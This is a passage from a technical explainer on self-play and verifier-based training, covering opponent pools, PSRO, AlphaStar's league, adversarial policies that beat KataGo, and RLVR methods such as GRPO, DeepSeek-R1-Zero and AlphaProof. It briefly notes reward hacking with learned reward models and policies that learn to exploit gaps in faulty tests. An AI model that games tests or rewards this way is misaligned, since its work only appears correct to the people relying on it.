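| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | paper |
| 1, 1, 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | paper |
| 1, 2, 0 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 1 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0 | −1/5 | 1/5 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 | rock |

The advantage of the best reply to the pool shrinks from 1 to 1/6 in six rounds. At 102 strategies, the pool contains 34 rocks, 35 papers and 33 scissors, and the best reply gains only 1/102 per game. The newest strategy still cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back, staying on each for three rounds. Only the pool as a whole approaches the equilibrium, so a player who wants to be hard to beat has to draw a strategy from the pool at random for each game.

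In any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, the average of the pool converges to a Nash equilibrium. This is the strongest guarantee among the methods here, but it assumes that the program finds the true best reply in every round, and a neural network only approximates it. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the pool keeps growing and the program plays many of its games against old opponents that it already beats nearly every time.

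### A pool of past versions

OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2, used a compromise that took less computation. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions to avoid "strategy collapse", in which a program forgets how to play against other opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

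Each of the $N$ past versions had a quality score $q_i$, and versions with higher scores were more likely to be the next opponent. Whenever the current version beat opponent $i$, the score fell:

$$q_i\leftarrow q_i-\frac{\eta}{N p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of picking that opponent and $\eta=0.01$. Dividing by $p_i$ makes the drop larger for opponents that rarely come up, so two opponents that always lose have scores that fall equally fast on average. Opponents that the program often fails to beat keep their scores for longer and appear more often.

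A method like this uses little more compute and storage than ordinary self-play, since it only has to store old versions and update their scores, but it has not been proven to converge. The weighting of old versions also matters. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that drawing uniformly from a growing history favors early versions, which have had more chances to be picked. When they tried to correct this by favoring recent versions, the cycling returned.

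A pool of past versions also contains only strategies the program has already used. If it never tried some line of play, no past version can use that line against it. Human players found exploits in OpenAI Five, as Czarnecki and colleagues note, and a similar gap later caused problems in Go.

### Response oracles

*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, choose the mixture of opponents more carefully than fictitious play does. Each round has four steps:

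1. Every policy in the pool plays every other, which gives a table of win rates.
2. A solver finds a Nash equilibrium of that table, meaning a mixture of the pool's policies that none of them can beat on average.
3. A training procedure, the "oracle", looks for a new policy that beats this mixture.
4. The new policy joins the pool.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool starts with only rock, the oracle adds paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is paper alone, since paper beats rock, so the oracle adds scissors. The equilibrium of all three is an equal mixture, which nothing beats, so the method stops. It finds the exact equilibrium after adding two strategies, while fictitious play only approaches it.

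The method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of the whole game if the game has a finite number of strategies and the oracle always finds the best reply. No policy in the pool can beat the pool's own equilibrium, so any reply that does must be new. The pool therefore grows until no reply beats its equilibrium, and it can't grow forever because the number of strategies is finite. But that number may be so large that the guarantee means little in practice. Czarnecki and colleagues put the number of distinct strategies for tic-tac-toe above $10^{567}$.

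A pool of $n$ policies also needs about $n^2/2$ match-ups to fill the table, and the results depend on the win rate a new policy needs to join the pool. Hernandez and colleagues varied that threshold over runs of 12,000 games. When a new policy had to win 70% of 30 test games, the run took more than 36 hours, and the solver used 95% of that time. At 75%, the run took 98 minutes. At 85%, it took four minutes because no new policy qualified. The untrained policy in the pool played almost at random, which is close to the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, so it was very hard to beat by that margin. Forgetting still occurred in the version they analyzed in detail, which required winning 72% of 50 games: policies after the 37th lost to versions 20 to 26.

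Balduzzi and colleagues point out another limit. In the disc game, any pool that contains weak versions of rock, paper and scissors already has the right equilibrium, so the method stops, although stronger versions would win more decisively against a flawed opponent. Their alternative trains each useful policy only against the opponents it already beats or ties, which pushes the strategies further apart. It outperformed PSRO, fictitious play and plain self-play on Colonel Blotto and a related game across a wide range of computing budgets. They warn that it could also fill the pool with policies whose tricks work against only one opponent.

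### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind combined several of these ideas in AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game with hidden information and thousands of decisions per match. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how they trained a *league*, a population of policies in training and frozen copies of earlier ones. The main reward came from wins and losses.

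The *main agents* are the policies that DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past players from the whole league, and 15% against past main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters. When no opponents of this last kind were available, they used that 15% for self-play instead.

The program chose among past players by giving each opponent a weight of $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the main agent's chance of beating that opponent and $p$ controls how strongly the weights favor hard opponents. With $p=2$, three opponents that the main agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. Under uniform averaging, a player in a pool of 500 that beats the main agent every time lowers the average win rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, so there is little reason to fix the problem. The weights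 give that player a large share of the games.

*Main exploiters* trained only to beat the current main agents. Once one won more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter restarted from a policy that imitated human players. The main agents then had to learn to defend against the copy. *League exploiters* trained against all past players to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. Unlike a main agent's past selves, exploiters can find strategies that the agent has never used.

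Vinyals and colleagues measured the contribution of each part in smaller experiments on one map, with one of the game's three races on both sides. First they varied how the main agents chose opponents, without any exploiters:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, weighted towards the hardest | 1,273 | about 70% |
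| Half latest, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | about 70% |

Training only against the latest version made the agent strong on average but prone to forgetting. Training only against past versions prevented much of the forgetting but slowed learning, and mixing the two kept most of both benefits. Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The same additions raised a measure of the whole league's performance against other leagues from 6% to 35% and then 62%. The league also relied heavily on human games. An agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149.

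In the full run, the three main agents finished above 99.8% of ranked human players. The equilibrium of the league put most of its weight on recent players, which suggests training didn't cycle much. Over time the main exploiters got worse at beating the main agents, and the main agents got better against test players that followed human strategies they hadn't trained against.

AlphaStar's league trained 12 policies in parallel for 44 days, each using 32 of Google's specialized chips and 16,000 simultaneous matches. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to repeat the league with far fewer resources. That attempt used one main agent and four exploiters, generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed, and trained on them at 1/30 of its speed.

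The guarantee for fictitious play doesn't apply to AlphaStar's league, because the league uses unequal weights and approximate replies, so the evidence that the league works is experimental. Its protection depends on how good the exploiters are. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with specific goals found weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's did. In the tests against people, AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents couldn't study its games and prepare. Vinyals and colleagues say that these conditions don't directly measure how easily a repeat opponent could exploit it.

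## Weaknesses that self-play left in Go programs

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in nearly every game but loses to human amateurs.

An *adversarial policy* is a policy trained only to beat one particular program, the *victim*. The one trained against KataGo forms a cycle with KataGo and amateur players, because it beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat it. Under the spinning-top hypothesis, we would expect few such cycles around a program as strong as KataGo. But the hypothesis's claim that stronger players beat weaker ones holds only on average, and this attacker is an exception.

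### How the attacker learned to win

The attacker trained with AlphaZero's method, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from positions where it was about to move. In ordinary self-play, the search uses one network to predict both sides' moves. The attacker's search instead sampled KataGo's moves from KataGo's own network, which the attacker could query on any position but whose parameters it could not access.

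The attacker's network began with random parameters and would have lost almost every game to KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early version of KataGo from its published training history, and moved to later versions as the attacker's win rate rose. Then they increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained needed only 20 days of computing on an Nvidia V100 graphics chip, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by exploiting how a game ends. A game ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are doomed and remove them, but the computer rules KataGo trained with count every stone left on the board. KataGo passed while doomed enemy stones still stood in its territory, and lost on points. After Wang and colleagues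 added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the outcome can still change, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched program and got an attacker with a different strategy. It took 2,223 chip-days, about 14% of KataGo's own compute (10% by a later estimate). It also beats KataGo without the patch. These are its results, using 600 simulations per move:

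| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 simulations. Ten million take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

### The ring of stones

In Go, neighboring stones of one color form a group, and the opponent captures it by filling all the empty points next to it, called its *liberties*. The attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a large ring, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. Human players find it easy to save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring, which usually decides the game.

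For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically puts its own chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. This helps explain why search is a weak defense. Search averages the network's estimates of the positions it reaches, and those estimates share the same error while the ring is still on the board, so search corrects the error only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

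Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a head start that would let a human professional beat any opponent almost every time. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs. The attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of theirs. Since a person can apply the strategy to unfamiliar programs, it can't depend on one memorized sequence of moves.

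### Why self-play did not correct the error

The rules of Go gave the right winner in every KataGo training game, but those games almost never included large rings. Suppose one training position in 10,000 contains a ring, and the network values it at 0.98 when the player goes on to lose. The squared error there is $(-1-0.98)^2\approx3.9$, but it adds only about 0.0004 to the average loss. Lowering the squared error on every other position by 0.0004 would reduce the average loss by about as much as fixing the ring position. Because all positions share the same parameters, the network is under little pressure to learn a special rule for rings.

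Wu gives a similar explanation in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an All Things Go podcast interview that Go Magic published in edited form. He says that rings probably appeared in the training data, but very rarely, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and gets rings wrong.

The programs probably also learned little from the few rings that did occur in self-play. Both sides made the same wrong estimate, so the results could keep confirming it, as they can in AlphaZero when both copies overlook a defense. Random exploratory moves were unlikely to help, because capturing a ring takes a long series of coordinated moves.

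A change to KataGo's training supports the coverage explanation. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and they kept the same judge. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against KataGo with 32 simulations per move, and about 6% of its games against KataGo without search.

Wu has also suggested that the network's design contributed. KataGo's network is mostly *convolutional*, so each layer mainly passes information between neighboring points on the board. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. In a ring, the totals could circle back and include the same liberties again. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but left the rest much the same, the error usually disappeared, which fits his theory but does not prove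 that the network counts this way. The two explanations are compatible, because a faulty counting rule can persist only if training rarely includes positions that expose it.

### Three defenses

The defense had stopped Wang and colleagues' attacker, but after they trained it for another 1,155 chip-days against the defended versions, it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 simulations.

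In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more attack positions, and two other defenses. For each one, they trained new attackers, mostly by adapting existing ones:

| Defended program | Simulations per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
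| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Training on attack positions.** By this time, a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with rings. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the attackers that had beaten the December version. Tseng and colleagues then found another attacker that beat the May version by getting it to build a larger, oblong ring.

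Researchers also found a weakness in KataGo unrelated to rings. In the *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones in a position where it would normally recapture one. Go's *superko* rule forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the attacker arranges the board so that the rule blocks the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids. The attacker won 91% of its games against the December version at 512 simulations, but did much worse against deeper search.

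Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. With a modest amount of search, each new defender usually beat all earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker still beat the ninth defender in 42% of games at 65,536 simulations, using a ring of stones with a small group inside.

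They also trained a separate attacker against the final defender, without access to the intermediate versions. This attacker found another form of ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 simulations, after using less than 5% of the defender's compute. It won only 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the defense did make some attacks fragile. But the defense also reduced ordinary strength. The original, undefended KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 simulations.

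Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program by self-play, replacing the convolutional network with a *transformer*, in which every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other. They estimated that it played at the level of top human professionals at 32,768 simulations per move. The original attacker, unadapted, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 simulations, and an adapted attacker won 78% at 65,536. The attacker's compute share in the table is high because the new program trained for only 563 chip-days and the figure includes all of the original attacker's training. The adaptation alone took less compute than the program's own training.

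The result suggests that convolutional networks are not the only cause, but the network's design still matters. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The original attacker played both from 24 openings that already contained a ring, with 30 games per opening. It won 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. Both networks had learned from human games, not from self-play. The attacker also did not adapt to either network, which makes this a weak test, since the defenses that Tseng and colleagues broke had also worked well against old attackers.

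Older Go programs often misplayed a complicated opening known as the "flying dagger", and KataGo's developers had filled this gap in coverage with hand-made training positions. Tseng and colleagues did not include those positions when they trained their transformer program. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the weakness seems to have reappeared in a game against the professional Ryan Li.

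### Whether the weakness has closed

The last KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and training has continued since. In the podcast interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". He thinks there are too many combinations to cover by hand, because the outcome of a fight can depend on how many liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. People usually understand the idea after a few examples, while the network needs many examples of each variation.

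KataGo had played more than 95 million training games in its current run by mid-2026, according to its training site. That summer the project released transformer networks, which AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes as significantly stronger and less prone to misreading complicated fights. Neither page reports a test against a newly trained attacker. The ratings on KataGo's site come from games between KataGo networks, so they could keep rising even if every network shared the same blind spot.

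### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating measures how a program does on average against the opponents that produced it. *Exploitability* measures how it does against the opponent best suited to beating it. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the players swap colors so that perfect play by both sides averages zero, the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}u(\pi',\pi),$$

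where $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the average score of opponent $\pi'$ against $\pi$. Nobody can compute this maximum for Go, but any attacker gives a lower limit. An attacker that wins a share $w$ of its games shows that $E(\pi)\ge 2w-1$. The original attacker therefore puts KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 simulations at 0.94 or more, out of a possible 1. The attack on the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations gives only 0.12 or more. That doesn't mean the true exploitability fell by the same amount, since a better attacker might raise the limit.

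An attacker that wins 27% of its games gives no useful limit, but it can still expose a serious mistake. Tseng and colleagues therefore use a second standard, which counts a program as *human-robust* if there is no point in its games where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a substantially better result. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur can almost always save the ring.

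More self-play alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. KataGo's total training compute nearly doubled between the version that Wang and colleagues first attacked and the May 2024 version, and the later training included attack positions. Ordinary self-play has no mechanism for making rare positions more common as training continues. Deeper search almost eliminated some attacks, but the best attackers still won about half their games at 65,536 simulations.

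Training against more varied opponents, such as the exploiters in AlphaStar's league, addresses the cause more directly, but it could take a lot of compute. In the nine rounds of attack and defense, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, and every attacker used some form of ring. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to train many different attackers with less compute, or using methods such as PSRO, but they did not test either idea on Go.

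The weakness isn't peculiar to KataGo, but it is unclear how far it extends. Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of Go games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and call for similar attacks on strong programs in other games.

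## Language models trained on checked answers, tests and proofs

A language model can train in a loop much like AlphaZero's if its finished work can be checked with an answer key, a set of tests or a proof assistant (a program that checks a formal proof step by step). This verifier takes the place of the rules of Go, but there is usually no opponent.

### From expert iteration to STaR

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced the *expert iteration* method and tested it on the board game Hex. A neural network (the apprentice) learns to imitate a tree search (the expert), which is slower but stronger. The network then guides the search in the next round, as AlphaZero's network does.

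This method inspired STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues. STaR uses no search. It trains the model on its own attempts that match the answer key, and these take the place of the expert. The model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters and at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 sums without written working. On a multiple-choice test of common sense it scored 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times larger that was trained to give answers directly.

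The common-sense test has five options per question, so a random guess passes one time in five. By the odds rule, a check that passes a fifth of attempts with bad reasoning multiplies the odds of good reasoning by at most five per round. Numerical answers are much harder to guess, which is one reason later work relied on mathematics.

### One training step

RLVR keeps the answer key but uses the policy-gradient update, so the model also learns from failed attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run in which each step used 32 questions and 16 attempts at each.

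Suppose one of the questions asks how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7. The answer is 128. Of the sixteen attempts, four give 128, nine give 142 (they forget to leave out the numbers below 100), and three give something else. A script extracts each final answer and compares it with the key, so four attempts get a reward of 1 and twelve get 0. GRPO then gives attempt $i$ the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

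where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the sixteen and $s$ is their standard deviation. Here $\bar r=0.25$ and $s=0.43$, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A majority vote would have rewarded 142. Dividing by $s$ makes rare successes count for more: if only one attempt had been right, its weight would have been +3.87.

Every token of an attempt gets that attempt's weight. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and trained on them in 16 batches, so by the last batch the policy had already changed 15 times since it wrote them. To stop it from moving too far on old attempts, GRPO limits the change. If $\rho$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, training maximizes

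$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ within the two limits. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, an accepted attempt stops pushing a token up once its probability has risen by 20%, and a rejected attempt stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%.

A coding task works the same way, with tests in place of the key. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. Ten of the sixteen programs sort the list from largest to smallest and return the second number. The other six remove duplicates first. On the list 5, 5, 4, the ten return 5 and fail, while the six return 4 and pass. The weights are +1.29 for the six and −0.77 for the ten. If no test contained a duplicate, all sixteen would pass and the policy would learn nothing from the task. Training with faulty tests can also teach the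 policy to exploit their gaps.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek used this method on a model that had only learned to predict text, without showing it any human-written solutions. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was an early public demonstration of how much a simple check could improve a language model. The reward was the sum of two checks, one for accuracy and one for whether the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

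Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% for a single attempt, and a majority vote among attempts raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work, went back over mistakes and tried other approaches, although the reward did not directly target any of this. An attempt in which the model catches an error is more likely to end in the right answer, so the update reinforces the habit of checking. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped.

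The answer check did not constrain how the policy reasoned. The reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the policy remained weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek added more training stages, some with learned rewards, to produce the released model, DeepSeek-R1.

### Proofs checked by Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, is closer to AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean as a sequence of *tactics*, commands that each reduce the current goal to simpler ones. A network proposes tactics, Lean applies them and returns the goals that remain, and a tree search explores the possibilities. A proof counts only if Lean accepts it with no goals left. The network trains on the results and guides the next search.

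Such a loop needs a large supply of statements to prove, and people had written few in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements, many of them variants of the same problem. Some translations misstate the original problem, and Lean doesn't catch this because it checks a proof only against the statement as written. Even a false statement can be useful for training, though, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them.

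For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the test. It generates many variants of the target problem and runs the same loop on them, so that the network adapts to that problem. This is possible without an answer key because Lean can check a proof that nobody has found before. Without Lean or an answer key, the model could learn only from its own judgments of its proofs.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated them into Lean by hand. The three included the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which is silver-medal level, though the computation took days and contestants have nine hours.

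Researchers have since used Lean's checks to train much smaller models. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model Lean's error messages so it could revise its proof within the same attempt. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of formal competition-style problems, training raised one model's success rate within 128 attempts by 2 percentage points, to 78.2%.

Lean can also report which tactic failed first. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses this to reward individual steps. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get one score, and the failed tactic and everything after it get another. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised one model from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F but made no difference on ProofNet, a benchmark of university mathematics (19.1% before, 19.0% after). Ji and colleagues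 had also tried, without success, to use Lean's feedback for rewards more detailed than a single verdict on the whole proof.

### Rewards that ignore correctness

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised doubts in *Spurious Rewards* about how much of these gains comes from the check. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

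| Reward given to | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Answers that match the key | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the original model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards don't depend on which answers are better, so their pushes up and down should cancel on average. The revised version of the paper by Shao and colleagues attributes the gain to the clip. The clip can have this effect when, for example, a token has a probability of 0.9 and the limits are 20% either way. The probability can't exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit of 1.08, and the clip never stops an upward push. But the clip does stop downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration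 vs Exploitation* (2025) also holds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

This model often reasons in Python code that it never runs. Answers with such code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with spurious rewards. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, and even a rise to 100% would have added less than 12. So the increased use of code can't explain the whole gain.

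*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to *data contamination*, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training text. On the paper's own test of new problems, only correct rewards gave consistent improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the new problems were freshly generated arithmetic, and that a model can get better at returning a familiar answer without getting better at solving new problems. Arithmetic is narrower than competition mathematics, so the result doesn't prove that every gain on MATH-500 came from memory.

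*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of both causes. It tested whether the model could complete a question after seeing only part of it. On MATH-500, training with spurious rewards made the model better at completing questions where its answer had gone from wrong to right. On LiveMathBench, the training did not improve completion, but accuracy still rose slightly, and on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that training also brought out some existing skills, such as setting out a solution in a standard way. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination, but the Llama and OLMo models did not.

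The starting scores may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in this and similar papers with the models' official results, and argued that training should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score.

Other models depended much more on the check. The OLMo models made significant gains only with the answer key, and spurious rewards generally left the Llama models' scores about the same or lowered them. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate all the models' training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did clearly better with the answer key than with the other rewards, which changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These results support the view that the check helps, but they also make gains on Qwen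 models and old benchmarks weak evidence for any reward, including majority voting, which Shafayat and colleagues tested mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### New ability or better sampling

Even when a gain comes from the answer key, training may only make the model more likely to produce solutions that it could already find occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of solving it within $k$ attempts.

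Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 60% on the first but lowers it to 0.1% on the second. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 30%. With 128 attempts at each problem, though, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has only a 12% chance of solving the second.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt per problem, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. This held on every benchmark they tried, in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one set of science problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more within 128 attempts before training than after. In a separate run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts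 kept falling.

A model that makes many attempts can also reach correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On school mathematics, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Results on code tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, showed the same pattern. By contrast, a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat the original at every number of attempts. It had learned from a stronger model, while RLVR can only reinforce attempts made by the model being trained.

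*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that RLVR can build new abilities by improving and combining smaller skills the model already has. If a solution needs thirty steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it would complete all thirty about once in 4.5 million attempts, so no practical number of samples would find a solution. If training on easier problems raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes all thirty 21% of the time. The paper also cites controlled experiments on puzzles in which pass@k rose substantially after training.

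The two sides partly disagree about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts, so "already in the base model" is meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts. They used up to about 1,024 attempts, tested mostly small open models, and left open whether much larger training runs would overtake the original models.

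In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as debated. It cites Karan and Du, who sampled from the original model with its probabilities raised to a power, the same sharpening that Huang and colleagues analyzed. Karan and Du reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500 without any training. Later work found that this sampling can lower the accuracy of majority votes.

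Even if RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, the check still determines which of those answers become more likely. With a correct answer key, training reinforces the right answer rather than whichever answer the model already gives most often, as long as at least one attempt gets it right.

### What differs from a game

AlphaZero creates new positions by playing, but a language model in ordinary RLVR works through a fixed set of questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for the equivalent of 1.6 passes over about 208,000 questions. The policy learns nothing from a question when its attempts all pass or all fail, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers* that this is common even when the verifier is correct. Ji and colleagues therefore kept only the statements that their starting model proved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts. This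 left 3,800 statements for one model and 1,700 for another. Once the policy has mastered these, someone has to supply harder ones.

The answer check also covers only the final result. The result of a Go game comes at the end too, but the opponent can punish a bad move during the game, and the search gives AlphaZero a separate target for each move. When the final number in a mathematics answer is right, any wrong step gets the same positive weight as the correct steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that such rewards don't ensure that the written reasoning determines the answer, or that another checker could reach the same answer from it. Lean avoids part of this problem because it checks every step.

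Finally, the policy has no opponent to expose its weaknesses. One advantage is that a right answer stays right whatever other models do, so training can't cycle through answers that beat one another. But a test suite doesn't get harder as the policy improves. In self-play, a KataGo opponent could find a ring attack by chance. If a test suite never includes a list with duplicates, the policy can mishandle duplicates in every program it writes and still get full reward.

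## Language-model self-play with and without an external check

Once a model has mastered a fixed set of questions, it needs harder ones, which it can write itself. A *proposer* writes a task and a *solver* attempts it. One model can play both roles, or two copies can train in turn. Training also needs a correct answer to each new task, and no answer key exists for a question the model has just written. The answer can come from a proof assistant, a document, the rules of a game or the output of a program. If none of these is available, the usual substitute is a majority vote among the solver's own attempts.

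### Programs that supply their own answers

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets the answers from the Python interpreter. Every task concerns a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. For example, a program that adds up the even numbers in a list returns 10 for the input 3, 4, 6. The solver sees part of the task and has to work out the rest.

- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 10.
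- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that gives 10. The interpreter runs the program on the proposed input, so a list containing only the number 10 is also right.
- In *induction*, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program. The check includes pairs that the solver has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. A task enters training only if the program runs without errors, uses no package listed as risky, and gives the same output when run twice. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

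The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar r$ is the share of correct attempts at a task, the proposer earns

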